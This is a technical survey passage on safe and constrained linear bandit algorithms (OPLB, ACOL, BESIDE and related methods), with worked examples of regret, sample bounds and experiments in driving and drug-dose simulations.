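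Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set*, allow any compact constraint set and ask how its shape affects regret. An uncertain learner has to stay some distance Δ inside the boundary. The sharpness of a set is the greatest distance from any of its points to the nearest point that is at least Δ from the boundary. In two dimensions, this distance is 1.4Δ at a right-angled corner and 5.8Δ at a 20-degree corner. If the best arm's measurement lies in a sharp corner, the learner has to stay further from it and loses more reward.

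Like Safe-LUCB, their algorithm begins with random pulls of arms that are safe under every permitted A, then chooses optimistically among the arms it has certified as safe. The initial set must have a nonempty interior so that the random pulls cover all directions. Regret is of order T^(2/3) if every point in the set of achievable safe measurements lies in a polytope that has a nonempty interior and is contained in that set. Every compact convex set with nonempty interior meets this condition, but sets with isolated points or infinitely thin spikes do not.

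Two separate discs also satisfy the definition, so the learner may eventually use an island that SafeOpt could not reach. This is possible because the model is linear, so the first phase provides information about arms the learner has never pulled. A small island takes longer to become usable. If its radius is 0.1 and the learner has to stay 0.2 away from the boundary, no point on the island is far enough inside. The more general guarantee is also weaker, with regret of order T^(2/3) instead of the √T for connected unions.

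### Randomising over arms

None of these conditions helps when the action set is a few unrelated arms. Pacchiano and colleagues handle this case by constraining the expected cost of a random choice. If π is a distribution over arms, its expected cost is φᵀx_π, where x_π is the average arm under π. Mixing two distributions gives another distribution, so the set of distributions is convex even if the action set is not. The learner can therefore mix the best distribution with one that always chooses the safe start, which is enough for the shrinking argument.

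Their algorithm OPLB (Optimistic-Pessimistic Linear Bandit) chooses the distribution with the highest upper bound on expected reward among those whose upper bound on expected cost is at most c, then draws an arm from it. The reward bound uses the same widening factor as LC-LUCB. The action set can be arbitrary and can change every round, as long as it contains the safe start. Regret is of the same order as for LC-LUCB.

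For a multi-armed bandit with K arms, the choice is a linear program. Let uₐ be the upper bound on the reward of arm a, vₐ the upper bound on its cost, and πₐ its probability. The algorithm OPB (Optimism-Pessimism Bandit) solves

maximise Σₐ πₐuₐ subject to Σₐ πₐvₐ ≤ c, Σₐ πₐ = 1 and πₐ ≥ 0.

Suppose c = 0.5 and the learner has already estimated all the arms so well that the upper bounds are close to the true means:

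| Arm | Reward | Cost | Probability in the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe start | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second arm | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Third arm | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The expected cost is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5, which equals the threshold, and the expected reward is 0.66. Over 1,000 pulls, the learner pulls the third arm about 200 times, each time with a mean cost of 0.9, far above the threshold. A learner that had to be safe at every pull could get an expected reward of at most 0.6 per pull, from the second arm. The two kinds of regret are not directly comparable, because one is measured against the best distribution and the other against the best safe arm, which has a lower expected reward.

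An optimal solution needs at most two arms, because the program has only one cost constraint besides the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. With m cost constraints, it needs at most m + 1 arms.

The program also shows how the learner can start without information about the other arms. If no cost exceeds 1, the learner can choose an untested arm with probability (0.5 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), about 44%, and the safe start otherwise. The expected cost is then at most 0.5, whatever the untested arm's cost. Each pull of the untested arm gives a direct reading of its cost.

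OPB's regret is of order (1 + (1 − r₀)/(c − c₀))·√(KT). Treating the K arms as a K-dimensional linear bandit and applying OPLB's bound would give K√T instead of √(KT), which is ten times as large for 100 arms. OPB is also easy to compute. OPLB's optimisation problem can be intractable even for a finite star-convex set, a case that LC-LUCB handles efficiently.

Randomisation also works for nonlinear costs. An arm halfway between two others may then have a higher cost than either, so star-convexity no longer ensures a safe path. But if the learner chooses between the two arms with equal probability, the expected cost is always the average of their costs. Pacchiano and colleagues use this to extend OPLB to known classes of nonlinear functions, with regret that depends on how many arms the learner must try before it can predict the rest.

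## Finding the best safe arm when learning may break the constraint

A learner that only has to return a safe arm can pull an untested arm to find out whether it is safe, so it doesn't need to approach the arm gradually through segments, neighbouring arms or random mixtures. It still has to find the best safe arm in as few pulls as possible, and the most useful arms to pull are often unsafe.

Lindner and colleagues call this problem constrained linear best-arm identification. The action set contains K arms with known rewards, and each pull returns only a noisy cost. The learner must return the best safe arm, x⋆, with probability at least 1 − δ.

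The following example has five arms in four dimensions, with c = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and normal noise of variance 1.

| Arm | Features | Reward | Mean cost | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.40, unsafe |
| B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.40, safe |
| C | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.02, safe |
| D | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.15, unsafe |
| E | (0, 0, 0, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.11, safe |

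The best safe arm is E.

### Which arms make the problem hard

To return E, the learner has to determine that E is safe and that A and D, which have higher rewards, are unsafe. It doesn't have to determine whether B and C are safe, because their rewards are lower than E's. This saves many pulls, since C is much closer to the threshold than any other arm.

Lindner and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of pulls from the smallest change in φ that would change the answer. Suppose that under another cost parameter φ′ a different arm is best. A learner that is reliable in both problems must collect enough data to tell them apart. Let p(x) be the share of pulls that go to arm x, and let V_p = Σₓ p(x)xxᵀ, so that the design matrix after n pulls is nV_p. With normal noise of variance 1, the expected log-likelihood ratio between the two problems is

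(n/2)(φ′ − φ)ᵀV_p(φ′ − φ),

and it has to reach at least log(1/(2.4δ)).

The answer changes if x⋆ becomes unsafe, or if an unsafe arm with a higher reward becomes safe. Either way, φ′ has to move the cost of some arm x by that arm's margin. The change that does this and is hardest to detect makes (φ′ − φ)ᵀV_p(φ′ − φ) equal to margin²/‖x‖²_{V_p⁻¹}. The expected number of pulls is therefore at least 2 log(1/(2.4δ))·H, where

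H = min_p maxₓ ‖x‖²_{V_p⁻¹} / margin(x)²

and the maximum covers only arms with at least the reward of x⋆. An arm makes the problem hard if the pulls reveal little about it or if its cost is close to the threshold. Arms with less reward than x⋆ drop out because the answer stays the same whether they are safe or not.

In the example, a plan that gives A a share p_A of the pulls and D a share p_D has the ratio 6.25/p_A for A, 44.4/p_D for D and 29.8/p_D for E. E points in the same direction as D, so pulls of D also measure E, and E needs no pulls of its own. The best plan gives 88% of the pulls to D and 12% to A, and all of these pulls are unsafe. This makes H = 50.7, and any learner needs at least 215 pulls on average.

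Computing the plan requires knowing φ. Lindner and colleagues call a learner that knows φ the oracle and use it as a benchmark for practical algorithms. They prove that the oracle needs on the order of H pulls, up to logarithmic factors.

H is at most d divided by the square of the smallest margin in the action set. This follows from a 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which shows that some plan keeps ‖x‖²_{V_p⁻¹} at or below d for all arms at once. In the example, this worst-case bound is 4/0.02² = 10,000, about 200 times H, because the smallest margin belongs to the irrelevant arm C.

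The worst case occurs when d orthogonal arms all have margin m and only the arm with the lowest reward is safe. The learner then has to determine whether each arm is safe, and pulling one arm gives no information about the others, so H = d/m². Lindner and colleagues' looser condition for equality, that the arms are linearly independent and have the same constraint value, isn't sufficient. If all d orthogonal arms are safe, they meet that condition, but the learner only has to certify the one with the highest reward, so H falls to 1/m².

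In the plain multi-armed bandit, H is the sum of 1/margin² over x⋆ and all arms with higher rewards. Cai and Kandasamy (2025), in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, prove a similar bound for arms with several constraints that the learner can test separately, such as a drug's toxicity and solubility. Their learner doesn't know the rewards either, so it may also have to pull arms with lower rewards. It can rule out a drug with a higher reward by finding one violation, and the largest is the easiest to find. To certify the best safe drug, it has to check every constraint. With margins of 0.2 and 0.1, ruling out a drug that violates both constraints adds 25 to the bound, while certifying one that meets both adds 125.

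H also matters when the number of pulls T is fixed in advance. In *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, Bian and Tan (2025) prove that the probability of recommending the wrong arm after T pulls can shrink no faster than roughly exp(−ΓT), and they give an algorithm that reaches this rate. Their learner has to estimate both reward and cost. If the reward is known and the noise has variance 1, their formula for Γ reduces to 1/(2H). In the example, about 230 more pulls would then make an error ten times less likely, once T is large.

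### ACOL: pulling to settle the undecided arms

Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), the main algorithm of Lindner and colleagues, approximates the oracle's plan without knowing φ. It keeps a set U of undecided arms, which at first contains all arms, and it works in rounds. In round t, the learner takes four steps:

1. It chooses the shares p that minimise the largest ‖x‖²_{V_p⁻¹} among the arms in U. Let ρₜ be this minimum.
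2. It makes Nₜ = 2^(2t+3)·log(K/δₜ)·ρₜ pulls in these proportions, where δₜ = δ²/t².
3. It estimates φ from this round's pulls alone and gives each arm the interval φ̂ᵀx ± √(2 log(K/δₜ))·‖x‖_{V⁻¹}.
4. It removes from U every arm that it can now decide.

An arm leaves U if its interval lies entirely on one side of c, which shows whether it is safe. It also leaves if its reward is lower than that of an arm already certified as safe. The learner stops when U is empty and returns the certified arm with the highest reward.

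The set U determines which intervals the learner tries to narrow, but the learner can pull any arm to do so. It may keep pulling an arm it has already shown to be unsafe if that arm is the most informative about the others. The shares rarely give whole numbers of pulls, so ACOL applies a standard rounding procedure and slightly lengthens each round to compensate.

The learner fixes all pulls of a round before the round begins, so it can use the narrower intervals for fixed plans. The interval formula used here omits the factor of 2 inside the logarithm that covers errors in both directions, but the values of δₜ are small enough that the total probability of a wrong interval is still at most about 3.3δ², or 0.8% for δ = 0.05.

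### Two rounds by hand

In round 1 all five arms are undecided. The best plan divides the pulls equally among A, B, C and D, which gives ρ₁ = 4. Since δ₁ = 0.0025, the formula requires 973 pulls, which we round up to 976 so that each of the four arms gets 244. The intervals have half-width 0.25 for these arms and 0.15 for E. Suppose the estimate is φ̂ = (0.95, 0.05, 0.53, 0.62).

| Arm | Interval after round 1 | Result | Interval after round 2 | Result |
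|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 to 1.20 | Unsafe | | |
| B | −0.20 to 0.30 | Safe | | |
| C | 0.28 to 0.78 | Dropped, less reward than B | | |
| D | 0.37 to 0.87 | Undecided | 0.545 to 0.795 | Unsafe |
| E | 0.22 to 0.52 | Undecided | 0.33 to 0.48 | Safe |

The estimated cost of C is on the wrong side of the threshold, but this does no harm because B is certified and has a higher reward. The learner can therefore drop C without deciding whether it is safe. Certifying C would probably have taken five rounds, with about 89,000 pulls in the fifth alone.

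Only D and E remain, and both point in the fourth direction. In round 2, the best plan is to put every pull on D, the longer arm, so ρ₂ = 1. With δ₂ = 0.000625, the round takes 1,151 pulls. If the new estimate of the fourth entry of φ is 0.67, the half-widths of 0.125 for D and 0.075 for E are narrow enough to decide both arms. The set U is then empty, and the learner returns E.

The learner never pulled E and certified it using only pulls of D. Of its 2,127 pulls, 1,639 were of unsafe arms. Bian and Tan go further and use one set of arms for pulling and another for the recommendation. They require only that every arm in the second set is a linear combination of arms in the first.

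If the learner had kept dividing its pulls equally among the four directions in round 2, it would have needed 4,604 pulls for the same precision. The total of 2,127 is still about ten times the lower bound of 215, partly because the learner pulls B and C 488 times, which the oracle's plan avoids, and partly because ACOL discards data after each round. Much of the remaining difference comes from cautious intervals.

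### How many pulls ACOL needs

The round length Nₜ makes the interval of every undecided arm at most 2⁻ᵗ wide. If the interval still contains the threshold, the arm's margin can be no larger than 2⁻ᵗ. The number of rounds is therefore at most

t̄ = log₂(1/smallest margin), rounded up.

Lindner and colleagues add up the round lengths and show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total number of pulls is at most of order

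log(K·t̄²/δ²) · Σₜ min_p maxₓ ‖x‖²_{V_p⁻¹}/margin(x)²,

where the sum runs over the rounds up to t̄ and the maximum in round t covers the arms still in U. Each term has the same form as H but a different set of arms. The lower bound counts only x⋆ and the arms with higher rewards, whereas ACOL works on every arm it has not yet been able to exclude. How close it comes to the lower bound depends on how quickly U shrinks to the arms that matter.

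In the worst case, the bound is of order d/(smallest margin)², up to logarithmic factors, the same as the worst-case value of H. G-allocation, a simpler method that always reduces the uncertainty about all arms, has a guarantee of the same order. ACOL therefore has a theoretical advantage only on problems where it can exclude many arms early. The bound can also overestimate the number of rounds. In the example, the small margin of C gives t̄ = 6, but the learner stopped after two rounds.

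### G-ACOL: deciding after every pull

A learner that works in rounds can't stop in the middle of a round, even if the data already settle the question. It also has to discard data from earlier rounds to keep the narrow intervals valid. In round 2 of the example, the learner ignored the 244 pulls of D from round 1.

Greedy Adaptive Constraint Learning (G-ACOL) replaces the fixed-plan intervals with adaptive ones, which hold after every pull. It always pulls the undecided arm with the widest interval, updates the estimate from all the data so far, and checks whether any arms can leave U. It uses the same rules as ACOL for removing arms and stopping.

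G-ACOL still returns x⋆ with probability at least 1 − δ, but its guarantee on the number of pulls is weaker because adaptive intervals are wider by a factor of about √d. In the example, suppose the learner knows that φ has length at most 1.5 and uses a regularisation of 1. After 2,000 pulls, β is about 8.0, compared with 4.2 for ACOL's second round, so the same half-width requires about 3.6 times as many pulls. G-ACOL can recover part of this loss because it keeps all its data.

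The greedy rule is also more limited because it pulls only arms in U. If G-ACOL had ruled out D before certifying E, it would have to keep pulling E itself, and each pull of E gives only 36% as much information about the fourth direction as a pull of D.

Lindner and colleagues suggest several shortcuts for users who can do without the guarantees. A user can set β by hand or pull undecided arms at random, which takes less computation. The user can also stop after any number of pulls and recommend the best arm certified by then.

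### What the guarantee still requires

ACOL does not need a convex or star-convex action set, or a safe starting arm. By pulling the untested arm x₁, it can solve the earlier pair of problems that no safe learner could solve, in which x₁ has a cost of either 0.4 or 0.8. With noise R = 1, the average of 150 readings falls on the correct side of 0.6 with probability at least 95%.

The mean cost must still be linear in the features, because otherwise the learner could not reliably estimate the cost of E from pulls of D. The learner must also know a bound on the noise. G-ACOL further requires known bounds on the length of φ and on the lengths of the arms, though a bound on the arms always exists when the set is finite.

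x⋆ exists only if at least one arm is safe. If none is, ACOL would empty the set U without certifying any arm as safe. Cai and Kandasamy handle this case by letting the learner answer that no arm is safe, which it can do only after ruling out every arm.

The sample bound also assumes that no arm lies exactly on the threshold, because a margin of zero makes t̄ infinite. The algorithm itself is affected only if x⋆ lies on the threshold, because the learner may then never certify it. Any other arm on the threshold counts as safe, so it cannot have more reward than x⋆, and if it has less, the learner drops it as soon as x⋆ is certified. In a finite set, unlike a continuous one, it would be a coincidence for x⋆ to lie on the threshold.

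The analysis covers a single cost, though Lindner and colleagues expect the same ideas to work for several linear constraints that must all hold. *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Linear Constraints* (2024) treats unknown linear constraints in general, but its learner looks for a policy with the highest expected reward instead of a single arm. In *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022), Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues also let the reward be unknown. They place the problem between ordinary best-arm identification and classifying every arm as safe or unsafe.

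### Synthetic experiments

Lindner and colleagues compare ACOL with the oracle, G-allocation and uniform pulls on two kinds of artificial problem. They use δ = 0.05 and normal noise with standard deviation 0.05, and report the median number of pulls over 30 random seeds.

The first kind, "irrelevant dimensions", extends the earlier eleven-arm test problem to d dimensions and gives the two arms near the threshold lengths 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The experiments vary ε with d fixed at 10, and vary d with ε fixed at 0.05. For ε = 0.05, H is 400 in any dimension (or 1 after adjusting for the smaller noise), because only the two arms near the threshold matter. The worst-case bound d/margin² grows with d and is 4,000 for d = 10.

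The results follow this pattern. G-allocation and uniform sampling need more pulls as the number of dimensions d grows, because they keep testing arms that don't affect the answer. The number of pulls stays flat for ACOL and the oracle. ACOL's first round has to cover all d directions, but it is short. For the same ρₜ, the fifth round is more than 256 times as long, and by then ACOL is testing only the direction that matters.

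For the second kind of problem, they draw n arms and the reward parameter at random from the unit sphere. They set φ = xᵢ − xⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two closest arms. With a threshold of zero, one of these arms is slightly unsafe and the other slightly safe, so it is hard to tell whether each is safe. They vary n with d fixed at 30, and d with n fixed at 30.

All the algorithms found the correct arm in both kinds of problem. Among those with a guarantee, ACOL came close to the oracle and needed fewer pulls than G-allocation or uniform sampling in every case. In a few cases it needed fewer pulls than the oracle, which Lindner and colleagues attribute mainly to slightly different round lengths. G-ACOL with its theoretical intervals needed more pulls than ACOL.

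Setting the intervals by hand reversed that order. With a constant half-width of 0.5·‖x‖_{V⁻¹}, chosen after minimal tuning on the first kind of problem, G-ACOL needed orders of magnitude fewer pulls and still always found the correct arm. Some of this gain may come from how the theoretical intervals are scaled. The paper's formulas omit the noise level, which amounts to assuming R = 1, but the noise in these experiments is 20 times smaller. The hand-set half-width is therefore ten standard errors, which is still cautious.

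Once the intervals are tuned, the rule for choosing arms has a less consistent effect. A variant that always pulls the undecided arm with the highest reward beat tuned G-ACOL on the unit-sphere problems, but G-ACOL did as well or better in all the other environments, including a small problem with ten arms on a line, also used to compare it with safe methods.

### Learning driving rules in a simulator

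Lindner and colleagues also test their algorithms on choosing a car controller, the case described earlier. The simulator has a three-lane road, the learner's car and a second car on a fixed path. Each arm is a precomputed controller, a sequence of 20 steering and acceleration commands. The features measure how often, or how strongly, a controller breaks each rule. The cost gives a weight of 0.8 to getting too close to another car, 0.5 to driving backwards, and 0.3 each to leaving the street and speeding. Violations of all the rules count toward a single threshold of 1. A controller that leaves the street for three steps and breaks no other rule has a cost of 0.9 and is safe, but a fourth step would make it unsafe. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a single cost may not suit rules that cannot be added up in this way.

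A pull tests one controller and returns a yes-or-no judgement, coded as 1 or −1. The features are scaled so that all costs lie between −1 and 1, and the judgement is 1 with probability (φᵀx + 1)/2. Its mean is φᵀx, so the linear model still applies. The simulator generates the judgements from a fixed φ, without human participants, so the experiment does not show how well a linear cost describes real preferences.

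Of the algorithms with a guarantee, ACOL needed the fewest pulls, but it still needed about 100,000. That many judgements would be expensive to collect from people. Setting the intervals by hand reduced the number to about 1,000, and G-ACOL then needed the fewest pulls.

The narrower intervals are less reliable here because yes-or-no answers are noisy. When Lindner and colleagues varied the interval width, the algorithms always returned the correct controller above a certain width, but not always below it. They could find this width because they already knew the correct controller. A user who doesn't know it can't check whether the intervals are wide enough, and if they are too narrow, the learner may return an unsafe controller without warning.

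### Constraints and penalties in changed scenarios

The driving rules could also enter the reward as a penalty. The learner would then look for the controller with the highest θᵀx − κφᵀx, where κ sets how much a violation counts. Lindner and colleagues compare the two approaches in three scenarios. The car should keep to a target speed in the first and pull over to the right in the second. In the third, it should keep its speed, but three vehicles block the road.

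The penalty needed a different weight in each scenario. A weight that worked in the first was too strong in the second, where the car did not pull over. It was too weak in the third, where the road was blocked and the car tried to drive between the other vehicles to keep its speed. With the rules as a constraint, the car pulled over in the second scenario and stopped in the third, without any adjustment. Even with the smallest weight that gave a safe controller in each scenario, the penalty led to less reward than the constraint.

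A small example shows how both problems can arise. Suppose there are three controllers and the threshold is 1:

| Controller | Cost | Reward | Reward − κ·cost with κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Medium | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Fast | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

The constraint selects the medium controller, the best safe one. No penalty weight κ does, because the medium controller beats the fast one only if κ is above 0.8 and beats the slow one only if κ is below 0.14. With κ = 0.5, the penalty selects the slow controller, which is safe but not the best safe one. If a new task triples all the rewards, the same weight selects the unsafe fast controller, while the constraint still selects the medium one.

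This comparison supports representing driving rules as constraints, but it is weaker evidence that the constraints ACOL learns would transfer. Lindner and colleagues appear to have used the true φ in all three scenarios, so errors in a learned φ would not have affected the result.

ACOL also learns only as much about φ as it needs for the current reward. In the five-arm example, it stopped without determining whether C was safe. If the reward changed so that C became the most valuable arm, the earlier findings that B and E are safe and A and D are unsafe would still hold. But the learner would still have to determine whether C is safe, which could take tens of thousands more pulls.

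A constraint learned with one car may also fail to transfer to another, because it depends on how the car moves. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) study methods that infer a constraint from examples of safe behaviour, such as a person driving through a forest without hitting a tree. They prove that these methods recover the set of positions and speeds from which that car can no longer avoid a collision, which is larger than the set of positions occupied by the trees. This set would be too small for a car with weaker brakes, so the learned constraint would allow some situations that end in a crash.

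Lindner and colleagues' learner receives judgements about whole controllers instead of demonstrations, so this result does not apply to it directly. But a person's judgement of what distance is too close may also depend on the car's brakes, and the experiment does not test this because all three scenarios use the same car.

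## Learning reward and constraint together

ACOL, the algorithm in the previous section, is given every reward in advance, so it can drop an arm as soon as it has certified that an arm with higher reward is safe. If the rewards are also unknown, the learner needs extra pulls to show that one arm has less reward than another. It can then rule out an arm by showing either that the arm is unsafe or that it has less reward than an arm already certified as safe, and one of these often takes far fewer pulls than the other.

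### Using the cheaper proof

Camilleri and colleagues designed the algorithm BESIDE (Best Safe Arm Identification) for this problem. Each pull returns a noisy reward and a noisy cost, and the learner may pull unsafe arms. The arms it can recommend may differ from the arms it can pull. Given a tolerance ε, BESIDE returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, an arm whose reward is at most ε below that of x⋆ and whose cost is at most c + ε.

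BESIDE works in rounds and halves its target precision each time. A round has three phases:

1. The learner makes pulls that narrow the cost intervals. It plans few pulls for arms that earlier estimates put far from the threshold or well below a certified arm in reward.
2. It updates the cost estimates and certifies the arms that now pass.
3. It makes further pulls to compare the rewards of the remaining arms with that of a certified arm.

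The comparison has to be with a certified arm, because losing to an arm that may be unsafe does not rule anything out.

The bound on the number of pulls uses three quantities for each arm x. The first is its margin m(x). The second, v(x), is the amount by which its cost exceeds the threshold, or zero if it is safe. The third, g(x), is the reward lead over x of the best arm whose cost is at least ε′ below the threshold, or zero if no such arm beats x. As before, p is a plan that divides the pulls among the arms. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of pulls is at most of order

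max_{ε′ ≥ ε} min_p maxₓ ‖x‖²_{V_p⁻¹} / (m(x) + v(x) + g(x) + ε′)²

\+ max_{ε′ ≥ ε} min_p maxₓ ‖x − x⋆‖²_{V_p⁻¹} / (v(x) + g(x) + ε′)².

The first term covers the pulls needed to determine which arms are safe, and the second covers the pulls needed to show that the other arms have lower reward than x⋆. An arm adds little to either term if it is clearly unsafe or clearly worse than a safe arm. The margin m(x) does not appear in the second term because a large margin does not help to show that a safe arm has a low reward.

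The lead g(x) depends on ε′ because the learner can use an arm for comparison only after certifying it. With a smaller ε′, the learner can certify more arms, which makes the other arms easier to beat but takes more pulls.

### Three arms

Camilleri and colleagues illustrate the bound with three orthogonal arms. One is safe and has the highest reward, one has almost as much reward but is very unsafe, and one is barely unsafe but has a low reward. The numbers below fit that description, with c = 0.5. The last two columns give 1/margin² and 1/(reward gap)², which are proportional to the number of pulls needed for each proof.

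| Arm | Reward | Cost | Deciding whether it is safe | Showing that it has less reward than arm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 11 | |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 6 | 400 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 2,500 | 2 |

BESIDE has to certify arm 1, rule out arm 2 as unsafe, and rule out arm 3 as worse, for a total of about 19. A learner that first determined which arms were safe would need more than 2,500, nearly all of it for arm 3. One that first ranked the arms by reward would need 400 to separate arms 1 and 2, although arm 2 is easy to rule out by its cost.

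The learner does not know in advance which proof will need fewer samples, so it has to estimate both quantities until it can complete one of the proofs. This is one reason why BESIDE does not always reach the lower bound that Camilleri and colleagues prove. That bound gives the number of samples needed by a learner that already knows the best arm and the shorter proof for each of the others, and only has to verify them. Camilleri and colleagues suspect that the bound is too low for a learner that must find this out.

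When every arm is obviously safe, BESIDE matches the known lower bound for ordinary best-arm identification, up to lower-order terms. If it can pull every arm it can recommend, it needs order d/ε² pulls in the worst case, times the logarithm of the number of arms and constraints divided by δ. On the hardest known problems without a constraint, which have about 2^d arms, this bound becomes d²/ε², and no algorithm can improve on that dependence. In this worst-case sense, unknown constraints make identification no harder.

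### Two sampling plans

In a linear bandit, the pulls that best compare two arms' rewards may reveal little about either arm's cost. Camilleri and colleagues show this with two candidates for recommendation, (0.25, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.5 + a) for a small a. The learner can pull only the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The reward is the first coordinate and the cost is the second, but the learner doesn't know this. The threshold is halfway between the two candidates' costs.

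The second candidate has a higher reward, so the learner must show that it is unsafe. For a = 0.01, the best plan for comparing rewards puts 98% of the pulls on (1, 0), since the candidates differ mainly in their first coordinate. The best plan for measuring the second candidate's cost puts about 40% on (0, 1). The comparison plan needs nearly nine times as many pulls to measure this cost equally precisely. As a shrinks, the comparison plan needs on the order of 1/a³ pulls, while BESIDE needs on the order of 1/a², up to logarithmic factors. A second example shows that using only the plan for costs can also waste pulls.

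### Experiments with BESIDE

The main comparison is between BESIDE and a baseline that first estimates how far every arm is from the safety threshold, then looks for the best arm among those it found to be safe. In one test, every arm is safe, but the best arm is very hard to certify as safe and the second-best is easy. The baseline needed up to about twice as many pulls as BESIDE in this test, with the largest difference at 100 arms. BESIDE also needed fewer pulls on randomly generated linear problems.

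The first of these tests used ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. An ε of 0.5 is a wide tolerance given the theory's assumption that all mean rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1. The result is therefore better evidence that the algorithm saves pulls than that it finds an arm that strictly meets the threshold.

Camilleri and colleagues also apply the idea to training a classifier. Each pull consists of requesting the label of one example, and the arms that the learner can recommend are classifiers. They seek high accuracy under a limit on the false discovery rate, the share of positive predictions that are wrong. BESIDE would be too slow with so many classifiers, so they use a heuristic. They train several classifiers on slightly perturbed labels, then request labels for two kinds of examples. Labels for examples that these classifiers mark as positive help to estimate the false discovery rate, and labels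 for examples on which the classifiers disagree help to compare their accuracy.

On the Adult data set, where the task is to predict whether each of 48,842 people earns more than $50,000 a year, the heuristic generally reached a given false discovery rate with half as many labels as random sampling. It also halved the labels needed for a given precision on the German Credit data. Both gains are over random sampling, which does not choose its examples, and the proof for BESIDE does not cover the heuristic. A constraint on only the final recommendation suits this application because an inaccurate classifier does no harm until someone uses it.

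### Strict safety and the tolerance ε

In the three-arm example, arm 1 is the only arm that BESIDE may return, even with ε = 0.3, because arm 2 exceeds the threshold by 0.4 and arm 3 falls short in reward by 0.7. The tolerance matters when an unsafe arm is close to the threshold and has a high reward.

A user who needs strict safety can run BESIDE with the threshold c − ε in place of c. The returned arm then has cost at most (c − ε) + ε = c. However, the reward guarantee then holds only relative to arms with cost at most c − ε, which excludes x⋆ if its margin is smaller than ε.

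Suppose the cost limit is c = 0.5 and there are three arms: Low, with reward 0.4 and cost 0.30; Middle, with reward 0.9 and cost 0.47; and High, with reward 1.0 and cost 0.53. Middle is the best safe arm, and its cost is 0.03 below the limit.

| Threshold given to BESIDE | ε | Arms it may return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | Middle or High |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | Low or Middle |
| 0.48 | 0.02 | Middle |

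Lowering the threshold to 0.45 rules out the unsafe arm, but the learner may then return Low and lose more than half the available reward. It may still return Middle, whose cost is below 0.5, but this is not guaranteed. A tolerance of 0.02 solves the problem because it is smaller than Middle's margin, but it makes the worst-case number of pulls about six times as high.

The user does not know the margin of x⋆ beforehand, so choosing ε means guessing how much reward is available near the threshold. If no arm has a constraint value of at most c − ε, the modified problem has no feasible arm, and if x⋆ lies exactly on the threshold, every positive ε excludes it.

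### Choosing which quantity to test

BESIDE observes the reward and every constraint value on each pull. Cai and Kandasamy's learner can test a drug's potency, toxicity and solubility separately. It chooses an arm and which quantity to test, and every test counts equally toward the total. The arms are independent, so testing one gives no information about another, and the learner may test unsafe arms without restriction.

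Their algorithm focuses on the remaining arms that may have the highest reward. At each step it tests the reward of the arm with the highest average and of its strongest challenger, the other arm with the highest upper bound. For each of these two arms that is not yet certified, it also tests the constraint that looks most likely to fail, since one violation is enough to remove the arm. The algorithm also removes an arm once a certified arm clearly has a higher reward.

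For normal noise with variance 1, the lower bound on the expected number of tests has the same form as with known rewards, 2 log(1/(2.4δ))·H, but H now adds up these contributions:

- An unsafe arm with more reward than x⋆ contributes 1/(largest violation)².
- An unsafe arm with less reward contributes the smaller of 1/(largest violation)² and 1/(reward gap to x⋆)².
- Any other safe arm contributes 1/(reward gap to x⋆)².
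- x⋆ contributes 1/margin² for every constraint, plus 1/(reward lead)² over the next-best safe arm if there is one.

The number of tests the algorithm needs matches this bound up to constants and logarithmic factors as δ goes to zero. For a fixed δ, a gap remains when arms have several constraints, because the learner has to find out which constraint an unsafe arm violates most.

Cai and Kandasamy compared their algorithm with four others on problems with five arms and three constraints each. The table gives each algorithm's number of tests relative to theirs, averaged over ten runs with δ = 0.1. TF-LUCB-C adapts an algorithm by Katz-Samuels and Scott that measures everything about an arm at once. The last column shows results for a simple elimination method that also tests everything.

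| Problem | Safety first | Reward first | TF-LUCB-C | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All better arms are unsafe | 0.58 | 3.09 | 1.77 | 1.81 |
| All arms are safe | 3.13 | 0.84 | 1.98 | 4.75 |
| Several kinds of arm | 4.00 | 3.47 | 2.78 | 4.06 |

Each fixed order performs best on the problem that suits it and badly on the others. The paper describes its own algorithm as only slightly worse than the best method on the first two problems, but on the first, the algorithm needed about 1.7 times as many tests as the safety-first method. The algorithm is mainly useful when the user does not know which kind of problem to expect.

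In the third problem H is about 281, which gives a lower bound of about 800 tests. Certifying that the best safe arm meets its three constraints, with margins of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, accounts for 225 of the 281, so most of the testing goes to that arm, however the learner handles the other arms.

A second experiment simulates a choice between four doses of secukinumab and a placebo, using results that Genovese and colleagues published in 2013 from a trial in rheumatoid arthritis. At most 50% of patients may have an adverse event, and at most 25% an infection. Only the 150 mg dose meets both limits, with rates of 46.5% and 20.9%. The 75 mg dose is slightly more effective, at 46.9% against 46.5%, but 61.2% of patients on it had an adverse event. The algorithm again needed the fewest tests.

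For δ = 0.1, the formula gives a lower bound of about 4,900 tests, over 80% of them for certifying the 150 mg dose. The simulation adds normal noise with variance 1 to each rate, far more than a yes-or-no outcome would have, so each real patient would provide more information than a simulated test. The model also fits clinical trials less well than laboratory work, because each patient who receives a dose reveals its effect and side effects together, and an unsafe dose may harm that patient.

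### When the answer is a mixture

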